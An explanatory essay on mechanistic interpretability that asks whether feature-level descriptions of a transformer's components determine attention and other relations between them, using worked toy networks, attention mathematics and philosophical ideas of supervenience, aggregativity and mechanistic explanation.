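# Whether descriptions of a neural network's parts determine the relations between them

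## The question and the parts of a transformer it concerns

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained neural networks use the numbers they have learned to compute their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, then test the hypotheses. The second step covers both the parts and their interactions, but it is not obvious that describing every part also settles how the parts interact.

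Suppose a language model is processing a sentence that mentions the footballers Luka Modrić and Lionel Messi and then the word "Madrid", and a researcher has a complete list of what the model represents at each word. Language models pass information between words through attention, in which the processing at one word draws on the results at certain earlier words. Can the researcher tell from the list which footballer "Madrid" will attend to? When Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, tried a sentence of this kind on Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the model's attention heads (the units that carry out attention) attended from "Madrid" to Messi, even though Modrić is the natural guess because he played for Real Madrid and Messi did not. They then generated 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", with four cities from the country and one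 from abroad. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own.

Nobody could have inferred that from the label "Madrid". It is harder to say whether a fuller description of the same parts would have been enough, and the answer depends on what the parts are.

### What is inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). It then keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Each layer "reads" from this vector and "writes" to it, which is the field's shorthand for multiplying by a matrix and adding the product. At any depth, the vector at a position is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and whatever the earlier layers have added. In GPT-2 Small,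 an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often study, the vector has 768 entries and passes through 12 layers, according to Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and the layers affect one another only through it. Apart from a normalisation step, reading from and writing to the stream are both linear, so a researcher can multiply the matrix with which an earlier part writes by the matrix with which a later part reads. The product, which Elhage and colleagues call a set of virtual weights, gives the earlier part's direct effect on the later one.

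One half of every layer is a set of attention heads (12 per layer in GPT-2 Small), which are the only parts of the model that move information between positions. At each position, a head computes three short vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Nanda illustrates them with a head that might help a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The query at "in" amounts to a request for the last token of a proper noun, and the key at "Tower" amounts to the information that this token is one. The two vectors line up, so their dot product, which is the attention score for that pair of positions, is high. A function called softmax then turns the scores between "in" and all the candidate positions (in models like GPT-2, the position itself and those before it) into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. Because they sum to one, how much "in"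 attends to "Tower" also depends on the scores of the other candidates.

The value at "Tower" carries different information, roughly "located in Paris". The head copies this to "in" and adds it to the residual stream there, which makes "Paris" a more likely next word. The key contains no information about Paris, and the value does not affect where the information goes. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head moves information from is separable from what it moves. The product of the query and key matrices, called the QK matrix, determines the attention scores, while the product of the output and value matrices, called the OV matrix, determines what information is added at the destination.

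The other half of the layer is an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. In GPT-2 Small, it expands the position's 768 numbers into 3,072 neurons, applies a non-linear function to each neuron, and maps the result back to 768 numbers. MLP layers probably do work such as looking up that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, though the boundary between their work and that of attention is not sharp.

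### Features, circuits and ablation

Neurons and heads both tend to respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, so a description of one neuron often turns into a list. Researchers have therefore moved from these parts to features. A feature is a direction in the network's activations that stands for something a person can name, such as "this text is Python code". A network can hold more features than its activations have dimensions if the directions overlap somewhat, an arrangement called superposition. Nanda thinks GPT-2 Small almost has to do this, because it has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and only 768 dimensions in its residual stream. Superposition causes interference, which means that a part that reads one feature also picks up a little of the others.

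Because of superposition, features do not match individual neurons, so researchers train a second, smaller network to find them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, whose encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all zero, and whose decoder rebuilds the vector from the nonzero ones. InfoQ (2026) gives a short account for lay readers. A transcoder is built similarly, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to reproduce the layer's output, so its features stand in for the layer's neurons. A person or, increasingly, another language model then reads the texts on which each feature is active and writes a label for it.

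These lists exist for Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of these models. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page lists autoencoders for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. The same team has since given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. The lists are never complete, so the researcher who knows every feature in the Madrid sentence is an idealisation. The rebuilt vector differs from the real one, and *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) includes the difference as an error term, which in one case hid the inputs being traced.

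Even an ideal list would not explain how information moves between positions, because a transcoder reads and writes within one position. If a feature at "Tower" influences a feature at "in", the influence must have passed through attention heads, about which the transcoder gives no information. The attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* map how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output on one prompt, but they take the attention patterns as given. Kamath and colleagues, some of whom built those graphs, concede that for many prompts the crux of the computation was why a head attended where it did, and that the graphs were useless without that information. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) similarly complain that little of the extensive work on finding features ties them to attention.

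A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers consider responsible for one behaviour, such as continuing a phrase that has appeared before. A component is anything a researcher describes individually, whether a neuron, a feature, a head or a whole circuit.

The standard test of whether a component matters is ablation, which means removing its contribution and seeing how the output changes. The simplest method is to set the contribution to zero. But if a neuron's value always lies between 100 and 102, later layers may rely on it as a constant, and setting it to zero will then disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function. Substituting the average value avoids this problem but can still produce a state the network never enters. Nanda gives the example of activations that all lie on a circle, whose average is the empty centre. A third method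 is to substitute the component's value from another input. The network does produce that value, but it may not fit with the rest of the computation on the current input.

### What it would mean for descriptions to fix relations

A relation is a fact about two or more components or positions together, such as "Madrid" attending to "Messi". People who ask whether a network's parts determine the relations between them may be asking quite different questions.

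A description of a network's parts may mean its weights. The weights, the wiring and the input text together determine everything about attention, and anyone who has them can run the network and observe it. This is true of every network, because the weights and wiring are the whole network, so it is not an achievement of interpretability.

"Descriptions of a network's parts" can also mean a list with one description per component. Such a list determines a relation if no two networks could share all the descriptions but differ in that relation. One pair of networks with matching descriptions but different attention is therefore enough to show that the descriptions don't determine attention, while showing that they do requires an argument that covers every network the descriptions fit.

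The answer then depends on what a description includes, as measurements by Luger and colleagues show. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and negative for vectors at wider angles. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a mean similarity of +0.17. Once the head has turned the country into a query and the cities into keys, the mean is −0.47 for the country's own cities and +0.01 for cities elsewhere. A researcher who had only the residual stream vectors, and who assumed that similar things attend to each other, would have guessed wrong. The researcher could have calculated the right answer with the head's matrices as well, but those matrices are the head's weights. If each description is exact enough to include its component's weights, the full list is a copy of the network and the question reduces to the trivial one.

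A second way to assume the answer is to include relations in the descriptions. "This head attends from a country to the city that does not belong to it" is short and in plain words, and it would have made Messi the better guess, but it is a statement about pairs of positions. Sharkey and colleagues define a component's functional role to include both what activates it and its downstream effects, which are effects on other components. Allowing such entries makes it easier to conclude that descriptions determine relations, and excluding them makes it harder. An answer in either direction therefore means little without a statement of what the descriptions contained.

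The remaining question is whether a description gathered on one set of texts holds on others. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that earlier work had studied for its part in tracking line width, where it attends from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text the same head also links the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" back to "interpret", and the pieces of years, attending from "776" back to "1" in 1776. The description of the year behaviour was also incomplete. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the features had revealed. The head that singles out foreign cities fits its description even less well. On real text, some of the passages that activate it most are not about places, and others mention only places from a single region. Kamath and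 colleagues say that their labels for heads name the role a head plays on the prompt under study, and that they do not expect it to be the head's only role.

It is an open question whether descriptions of single parts determine the relations between them, and also whether those descriptions hold for new texts. The two questions can have different answers. For example, a description might determine where a head attends on every prompt of one type but lead to wrong predictions on another type.

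### Three kinds of relation

Attention is a relation between positions, and each attention pattern is specific to one head and one text. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so it produces 144 attention patterns for each passage, and changing one word can alter many of them.

Components are also related to each other, most simply when one head reads what another wrote. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found that the odd-one-out head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". Features for Zambia were active at "a" because an earlier head had attended from there to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written those features at "a". The later head was therefore responding to an out-of-place country. When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, whereas with the other 51 African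 countries the median was 0.27. The relation between positions here depends on a relation between heads that isn't apparent from the words alone.

Other relations are between effects, where one part's contribution depends on whether another part is present. The circuit that continues repeated phrases is an example. If "James Bond" has occurred once and "James" comes up again, one head has already marked "Bond" as the token that follows "James", and a later head attends to the marked token and predicts it. Without the first head, the later one has nothing to match. A part can also contribute more when another is removed. GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", using heads that copy the right name to the end. Nanda reports that when experimenters ablate one of these heads, backup heads in later layers, which had copied the name only weakly,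 take over much of the copying. An experimenter who removed only a backup head would see little change and might conclude that it was unimportant.

Parts can be linked in this way even when neither can use the other's output, as with heads in the same layer, which run in parallel. Elhage and colleagues note that a head may give some token a weight of zero simply because a neighbouring head already attends to it and does the same job.

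## What the mathematics of attention settles

Attention between positions is the easiest relation between a network's parts to analyze exactly, because its formula is short. The formula also shows what a list of features leaves out.

### The score as a sum over pairs of features

Let x be the residual stream vector at the position that is attending, and y the vector at a position it might attend to. A head multiplies x by its query matrix Q and y by its key matrix K, and the attention score is the dot product of the results:

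score = (Qx) · (Ky) = xᵀWy, where W = QᵀK

The superscript T means that rows and columns change places, and W is the QK matrix. Elhage and colleagues prefer the form on the right, in which the query and the key no longer appear. Most models also divide the score by a constant, which doesn't affect the argument.

The score is bilinear in x and y. If x is a sum of several vectors, the score is the sum of the scores that those vectors would get separately, and the same goes for y. So suppose that x is a sum of features f₁, f₂ and so on, with strengths p₁, p₂ and so on, and that y is a sum of the same features with strengths r₁, r₂ and so on. Then:

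score = the sum, over every pair (i, j), of pᵢ × rⱼ × (fᵢᵀWfⱼ)

The feature list gives the strengths and directions but not the pair term, which is the number in brackets. Each pair term depends on two features, one at the attending position and one at the position it might attend to, and calculating it also requires W. When Kamath and colleagues applied this expansion to Claude 3.5 Haiku, they needed extra terms for each sparse autoencoder's constant bias and error.

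Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* that the number of pair terms behind a single score can grow with the square of the number of features. In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, the features at a position are the tokens, of which there are about 50,000, so the full table for one head has about 2.5 billion entries.

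The entries can't all vary independently, though. A head in GPT-2 Small has queries and keys of 64 numbers each, so its 768-by-768 QK matrix has a rank of at most 64. The matrix therefore responds to at most 64 independent directions, and about 94,000 numbers are enough to specify it. Anyone who had the feature directions and a well-chosen fraction of the pair terms could calculate the rest.

The architecture forces some other relations too. In a one-layer model, a head may attend from both "in" and "at" back to "keep", making "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. Elhage and colleagues observe that the head must then make "keep … in bay" more likely as well, because it copies the same information from "keep" to either word. They found many such mistakes in their small models.

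The labels people write for features are a poor guide to pair terms. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) use a model's weights to calculate how each feature shifts the next layer's queries and keys. They note that a feature can have a precise role in directing attention without matching any recognisable token in the inputs that activate it or the outputs it promotes.

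Normalisation complicates this a little, because many models rescale each residual stream vector to a standard length before passing it to a head, so a feature's contribution depends on what else is present. If a position holds one feature of strength 1, adding a second of equal strength at right angles to it increases the vector's length from 1 to 1.41, and rescaling the vector back to length 1 reduces the first feature's strength to 0.71. Liu and Deng normalise each feature separately, which ignores this effect. Kamath and colleagues use a linear approximation to the normalisation step.

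### Two networks with the same features

Two features are enough to show that the pair terms matter. Let the features be a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). The attending position holds a and can attend to only two earlier positions. Position 1 holds a, and position 2 holds b.

Two networks can agree on all of this and differ only in one head's QK matrix. In the first, the matching network, the matrix is twice the identity, which doubles a vector. The score is 2 for position 1 and 0 for position 2. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so position 1 gets a weight of e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. In the second, the swapping network, the matrix is twice the swap matrix, which exchanges the two coordinates. The scores are now 0 and 2, so position 1 gets a weight of 0.12.

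The same inputs activate each feature in both networks, and each feature has the same direction and the same strength at each position. Descriptions of these properties therefore don't determine attention. Rough facts about the matrices would not help either, since both matrices have rank two and double the length of every vector. Adding that feature a attends to feature a in one network and to feature b in the other would only include in the description the relation it was supposed to determine.

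An experimenter can ablate one feature at a time and record the effect as a fact about that feature, which may seem to avoid the problem. The table shows the weight on position 1 after several changes.

| Change | Matching network | Swapping network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Remove a from the attending position | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Remove a from position 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Add a third earlier position that holds a | 0.47 | 0.11 |

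Removing feature *a* from the attending position makes every score 0, so both networks split their attention evenly. The weight falls by 0.38 in the matching network and rises by 0.38 in the swapping network, so a record of only how much the feature matters would be the same for both. Removing *a* from position 1 does distinguish them, because the weight drops to 0.50 in the matching network but does not change in the swapping network, where *a* at position 1 added nothing to the score.

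The experimenter learns this only because the network applies its QK matrix during the test. An ablation result contains information about pairs of features, even though it seems to describe just one.

The pair terms also depend on which features the researcher starts from. Suppose another autoencoder described the same vectors with two different features: c, which points halfway between a and b, and d, at right angles to c. In the swapping network, c has a pair term of 2 with itself, d has a pair term of −2 with itself, and c and d have none with each other. The head that was described as attending from a to b is now described as one in which c attracts c and d repels d. The scores have not changed, but the score of 0 for position 1 is now the sum of +1 and −1. Friedman and colleagues leave it to future work to find readable descriptions for cases like this, where attention depends on a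 balance of positive and negative interactions.

### Competition between positions

The vectors and the QK matrix together determine the scores, but each weight also depends on the scores of the other candidates. In the last row of the table, a third position holding a joins the other two in the matching network, and the weight on position 1 falls from 0.88 to 0.47, although neither position 1 nor the attending position has changed. Position 1 still gets about 7.4 times the weight of position 2, because the scores of two positions fix the ratio between their weights, though not the weights themselves.

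This limits what the expansion into pairs can explain. Kamath and colleagues can list the pairs that raised or lowered the score at each position. But a head may attend to one word largely because something suppressed the scores of other words, and they have no automatic way to identify which suppression mattered.

Softmax also discards information. Adding a constant to every score does not change the weights, so scores of 7 and 5 give the same weights as scores of 2 and 0. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, have to allow for this when they match up the heads of separately trained models. For the same reason, a term in the expansion that pairs a feature at the attending position with the constant bias on the key side is the same for every candidate position and cancels, at least in models where the QK matrix does not vary with distance. A term that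 pairs the bias on the query side with a feature at a candidate position does not cancel. Kamath and colleagues found such terms in heads that help Claude 3.5 Haiku with multiple-choice questions. The bias makes these heads tend to attend to correct answers, whatever the attending position holds.

Elhage and colleagues add that entries of the QK matrix are not comparable between attending tokens, and that there is no obviously right way to normalise them. A pair term of 3 could determine what one token attends to but be negligible for another token whose other terms are all above 10.

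### The freedom in queries and keys

The network determines the relation between the query and the key more tightly than it determines either one, so separate descriptions of the two do not necessarily give the relation between them.

An invertible matrix M is one whose effect another matrix can undo. For any such M, replacing Q with MQ and K with (M⁻¹)ᵀK leaves every attention score the same, because the two changes cancel in the product QᵀK. For example, a query of (1, 1) has scores of 2 and 0 with the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles to each other. Doubling the first coordinate of every query and halving the first coordinate of every key changes the query to (2, 1) and the keys to (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). The scores are still 2 and 0, but the cosine similarity of the two keys has gone from 0 to −0.6.

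Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that lengths and angles among queries and keys are not properties of the function the model computes. The change that alters them leaves the residual stream as it was, so the objection does not apply to cosine similarities measured there. It partly applies to those that Luger and colleagues measured between a country's query and the keys of its cities. The sign of each cosine is unaffected because it matches the sign of the attention score, but in an ordinary attention layer its size could differ between two networks that behave identically.

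KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored keys, which it chooses by their cosine similarity to other keys. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that it performs well, but they show that it could discard different tokens in two networks that compute the same function. They suggest measuring the distance between two keys by the squared change in score when one replaces the other, averaged over the queries that the model really produces. This measure is the same in all equivalent networks, but it makes the similarity of two keys depend on the queries as well as the keys themselves.

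Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, in which queries and keys have definite lengths and angles. But they say that measuring these describes only one training run, and that anyone who wants to claim more must show that the geometry recurs across runs and random seeds, which researchers rarely do.

At least in the standard case, this is the only freedom. Tran and colleagues restate a theorem from 2025 about two attention layers that give identical outputs for every possible sequence of input vectors. The theorem assumes that all the matrices have the highest rank their shape allows and that no two heads in a layer share a QK matrix. Both conditions hold for almost all settings of the weights. The two layers must then have the same number of heads, and once the heads are matched, the query and key matrices of each pair differ only by some M, so their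 QK matrices are identical. In principle, then, one could recover every pair term from the outputs of the whole layer, but not its queries or keys. However, the theorem requires all possible inputs, and a trained layer only ever receives some of them.

Many current models restrict the freedom through rotary position encoding. A head with this encoding splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score then depends on the distance between the two positions, and a family of matrices, one for each distance, replaces the single matrix W. Tran and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, M can now only rotate and scale each pair of coordinates as a unit. This leaves 64 adjustable numbers in a 64-dimensional head, down from 4,096. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses such harmless changes of coordinates to make models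 easier to compress, but does not apply them to queries and keys because too few rotations remain to be useful. Grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key matrix, restricts the freedom further. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) shows that all the heads in a group must then use the same rotation. But Yao and colleagues point out that different coordinate pairs can still be scaled by different factors, which is enough to change the lengths and cosines of keys.

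Rotary encoding also makes the relation depend on distance. If the matching network rotated its one pair of coordinates by 90 degrees per position, the score between a and a would be 0 at a distance of one position, −2 at two and 2 at four. As Kamath and colleagues acknowledge, this information about position need not be present in the residual stream. A researcher who had every feature and the matrix W would still need to know how far apart the two words are and how that distance affects the head's score.

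### Features that need binding together

A similar problem arises inside a single vector when a text describes how two things are related. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a scene with a duck and a capybara. If a network represents the scene by adding a duck vector to a capybara vector, the sum is the same whichever animal is perched on the other. Even a complete list of the active features and their exact strengths would not show which animal is on top. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks are intrinsically limited in expressing such relations, and researchers have proposed many mechanisms in reply. Attaching features to each other or to roles is called binding.

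One way for a network to represent the ordered pair (x, y) is to compute Ax + By, where A and B are different fixed matrices. Suppose that duck is (1, 0), capybara is (0, 1) and the animal on top comes first. If A is the identity and B is the swap matrix, a duck on a capybara becomes (2, 0) and a capybara on a duck becomes (0, 2). The two results differ, so the order is preserved, but a researcher who knew the two features and not B would read (2, 0) as a strong duck feature and no capybara.

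Two dimensions are too few for this to work. Wattenberg and Viégas assume a high-dimensional space and random matrices that preserve lengths and angles, so that Ax and By barely overlap and later layers can distinguish them. The space must then hold twice as many directions, which increases interference. They see a parallel with attention, since a head multiplies a vector from one position by a matrix and adds the result to another position. The parallel isn't exact, because the matrices of different heads may not be far enough apart.

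If networks work this way, a sparse autoencoder would probably find each feature twice, once as A transforms it and once as B does. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. A labeller who wrote "duck" next to both would lose the relation even though the vectors contain it. Labels such as "duck on top" and "duck underneath" would keep it, but then the descriptions would include roles, and a reader would need to know A and B to see that the same two roles recur for every animal. The duplicates might also affect the output differently, in which case the best direction for detecting a concept would not be the best one for changing the model's behaviour.

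Binding can also involve several positions. One position might store the positional code of another, much as a pointer in a computer program stores a location in memory. Or two positions might carry matching identifiers. Wattenberg and Viégas cite work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that some language models seem to have a part of the residual stream in which similar vectors mark two tokens as belonging together. The identifier could be effectively random and different in each text, as long as only the tokens that belong together share it. This is a serious problem for the idea that a list of single features could be complete, because such a vector has no content apart from the relation, and an autoencoder trained to find recurring directions might miss it.

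Older proposals multiply features together. In one, the network forms a table of the products of every entry of vector x with every entry of vector y, and can recover x from the table if it has y. The table is far bigger than either vector, so most versions compress it. A variant for vectors of zeros and ones shuffles one vector and combines it with the other bit by bit. With m features there are m² possible combinations, and some, such as "inspiring architecture", may be too rare for an autoencoder to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas call features that standard methods miss for reasons like this dark matter. The evidence that real networks combine features in these ways is mixed. A study of CLIP, a model that links images and text, was largely negative, but there are some signs of such schemes in recurrent networks. Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural.

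Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for binding across positions in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They gave Llama 3.1-8B Instruct texts that place nine objects in nine labelled boxes and then ask where one of them is. They examined nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. By comparing query-key products for matching and non-matching boxes, they isolated two parts of the queries and keys. One, usually two or three dimensions, encodes the objects' order of appearance. The other, nine or ten dimensions, encodes which object it is. Swapping one of these parts between the keys of the correct box and another box moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

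### How much of the freedom trained networks use

The matching and swapping networks are artificial, and the argument depends only on their being possible. Trained heads may be much more alike than the algebra requires. If nearly all of them gave high scores to pairs of similar features, a researcher could usually guess from the labels where a head would attend, even though the labels do not determine it. Some heads do behave this way. Lee and colleagues also studied heads in Llama that pick out items of a requested category from a list, and found that the queries and keys for the same category line up. The head that attended from "Madrid" to "Messi" has the opposite tendency.

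Lee and colleagues also trained single heads on an artificial task, in which the head had to find the one position out of 16 whose two hidden variables matched those at the attending position. Because they had built the inputs, they could calculate the whole table of pair terms. When the head had at least as many dimensions as the two variables together, each component of a variable interacted mainly with its own counterpart. When it had fewer, components of one variable also interacted with components of the other. Heads of both kinds reached 99% accuracy in the version of the task with discrete variables, so a list of the variables and the success rate would not have been enough to tell which kind of table a head had learned. Lee and colleagues leave open how often heads in real language models have too few dimensions for the variables they compare. This can't be derived mathematically,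 because the algebra permits any QK matrix whose rank is no greater than the head's dimension, and which one a model learns depends on training.

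## What philosophers say about parts, relations and wholes

The matching and swapping networks contain the same features but attend to different positions. Philosophers use pairs like this to test for supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another if two things can't differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. El Greco painted only one of the two pictures, so who painted a picture doesn't supervene on its physical make-up. Likewise, attention doesn't supervene on the directions and strengths of the features at each position.

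Most philosophers take determination to be a stronger relation than supervenience. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, determination always implies supervenience, but supervenience can hold without determination. For example, every property supervenes on itself, so the relations between parts trivially supervene on any description that already includes them. A failure of supervenience is more informative, because it rules out determination.

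A weaker claim, weak supervenience, still holds. As defined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Appendix*, weak supervenience compares things only within a single possible world. Suppose each network is a world and the things compared are pairs of positions. In the matching network, any two pairs that hold the same vectors get the same score from the head, because the head ignores distance. A researcher who has measured that score once can rely on it throughout the matching network, but will learn nothing from it about the swapping network.

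### Intrinsic properties and arrangement

A thing has its mass, an intrinsic property, because of the way it is, while its weight, an extrinsic property, depends on how it interacts with the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) uses this example to introduce the distinction, but adds that the intuitive version probably conflates several distinctions. Plate, in *Intrinsic Properties and Relations*, notes that no account of the distinction has won general acceptance. The rough version is still useful for sorting what researchers write about components.

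A head's QK matrix is intrinsic to the head, because the head could have the same matrix in any network. A feature's property of being active on Python code is extrinsic, because earlier layers affect which texts activate the feature. Philosophers make a similar point about thoughts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* describes a duplicate of you who lives where people use "arthritis" for other conditions as well as inflamed joints. The duplicate's "arthritis" thoughts seem to differ in content from yours, even though you are alike inside. Similarly, a direction that stands for Python code in one network could stand for something else in a network with different early layers.

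Relations between a network's components do not supervene on the components' intrinsic properties alone, because they also depend on how the components are arranged. If the components are features, their intrinsic properties are not enough, as the matching and swapping networks show. Adding every head and MLP layer, with all their matrices, is still not enough, because order matters. Suppose that a residual stream holds a single number, that part A adds 3 to it, and that part B adds a copy of whatever number is there. Starting from 1, the same two parts give 8 if A comes first and 5 if B comes first.

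Everything about attention supervenes on the parts, their arrangement and the input text taken together, because nothing else enters the calculation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept this kind of supervenience when they say that a network's properties supervene on low-level mathematical facts. They add that researchers can know every part of a network exactly and still not understand the system. The philosopher Simon Blackburn, quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, thought that supervenience was usually uninteresting by itself and that the interesting thing was why it held, but in a transformer the reason is uninteresting too.

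The economist Herbert Simon drew a similar contrast in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He argued that a complex system is more than the sum of its parts only in the practical sense that someone who knows the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction still can't easily infer the properties of the whole. A person can therefore be a reductionist in principle and a holist in practice. But Simon assumes this person knows the laws of interaction. In a transformer, those laws are the matrices and the wiring, which a list of features does not include.

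### Nearly decomposable systems

Leaving relations out of the descriptions may not matter much when the relations are weak. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts fall into groups, with much more interaction within groups than between them. Athenarium's *Stacking dolls, hierarchies, and complex systems* quotes a later definition by Augier and Simon, which mentions the density and speed of interactions. If a language model were nearly decomposable, separate descriptions of its subsystems would give an approximately correct account of the whole.

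The architecture rules out only a few interactions. MLP layers never mix positions, and heads in the same layer can't use one another's output. But GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and in each pair the later head can use the earlier one's output. Simon noted that parts of physical and biological systems that interact strongly are usually close together, but that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions at a distance. Attention heads also allow such interactions between distant words. Whether a model is nearly decomposable therefore depends on how strong the interactions between its parts are after training.

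Finding out how a network's components are related requires measuring the links between them. Simon proposed identifying social groups from a chart of who talks to whom. An equivalent chart for a model would record relations between components, which descriptions of single components could not supply. Averaging a link's strength across texts could also mislead, since a link that is negligible on most texts might determine the output on a few.

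Simon expected systems that evolve to be hierarchical, and he explained why with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Each builds watches of about 1,000 parts and has to put the work down whenever the phone rings. When Tempus is interrupted, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of about ten parts, so he loses only the unit he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Evolution should likewise be much faster when stable intermediate forms exist.

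Simon's argument doesn't transfer easily to transformers, because training adjusts all the weights together instead of assembling the network from separate pieces. Even for the systems he had in mind, Simon hoped, but had not established, that connections cutting across the hierarchy matter less, according to a journal's introduction to *The architecture of complexity*.

### When a whole is only a sum

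In *Aggregativity*, the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt offers a stricter test. He calls a property of a system emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised. Such a property can still be explained by the parts and their organisation. A property that does not depend on organisation is aggregative, and it has to meet four conditions: swapping parts leaves it unchanged, adding or removing parts changes only its amount, cutting the system up and reassembling it leaves the property unchanged, and the parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing it. The mass of a heap of sand meets all four.

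Whether a transformer meets all the conditions depends on what one counts as its parts. Suppose a researcher runs one prompt and records the vector that each head and each MLP neuron adds to the residual stream at the last position. These vectors meet all the conditions, because the stream is their sum. If three of them contribute +2, +1 and −0.5 to the score for "Mary", their total is 2.5 regardless of the order or grouping in which they are added. The sum is exact up to the final normalisation, which rescales the whole vector before the model calculates its scores for the next word.

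The heads and neurons that produced those vectors do much worse:

- **Swapping.** Heads in the same layer can change places, since the model simply adds their outputs. Heads in different layers generally can't. In the circuit that completes "James Bond", the head that marks "Bond" must come before the head that looks for the mark.
- **Adding and removing.** Removing a neuron from the last MLP layer subtracts exactly that neuron's contribution, because only the normalisation comes later. Removing an earlier part changes the input to everything after it. Adding a position also changes the attention that the others get, as happened when the matching network gained a third position.
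- **Cutting up and reassembling.** In that three-position example, applying softmax to positions 1 and 2 gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and applying it to position 3 alone gives 1. Averaging the two groups gives 0.44, 0.06 and 0.50, but the true weights are 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. The error disappears if the researcher also keeps each group's total before normalisation (8.39 and 7.39) and weights the groups accordingly, so this failure costs only one extra number per group.
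- **Cooperation and inhibition.** The attention score multiplies a query by a key, so neither produces a score alone. Softmax then makes the positions compete. MLP neurons can also combine features: if a neuron responds only to input above 1, two features that supply 0.6 each have no effect separately but activate it together.

In *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006), Wimsatt warns that aggregativity is attractive in theory and easy to exaggerate, for instance by applying a result from one way of dividing a system to another. Someone who infers that components work independently because their contributions add up makes this mistake. Ablation experiments are needed to measure how far a trained model departs from additivity in practice, because the algebra can't show this. When a property fails a condition for aggregativity, the relations may still be calculable, but the calculation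 needs the organisation of the parts as well as the parts themselves.

### The mechanist reply

The new mechanists, a group of philosophers that includes William Bechtel and Carl Craver, think that explaining a mechanism takes more than a list of its parts. Rabiza (2026) reviews their work in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI). Bechtel and Abrahamsen hold that scientists must find a mechanism's parts, work out what each part does, and establish how the parts are organised to produce the behaviour. The scientists may then put the parts back together in a working model, a step called recomposition. Rabiza applies this account to neural networks and observes that looking at a single neuron in isolation does not reveal how it contributes to the network's behaviour.

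In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook use the example of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Chris Olah and colleagues studied. The team sorted the neurons in the first five convolutional layers into families by what they respond to, such as lines, curves or colour contrasts. Kästner and Crook call this a useful starting point, but say that an explanation also has to cover how the neurons interact. To find this out, the team traced the connections from the curve detectors back to the input. They found a circuit of about 50,000 parameters, in which simple edge filters feed into detectors for lines and early curves, which in turn feed into the curve detectors. A team member then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following the same plan, and it responded to images much as the original did.

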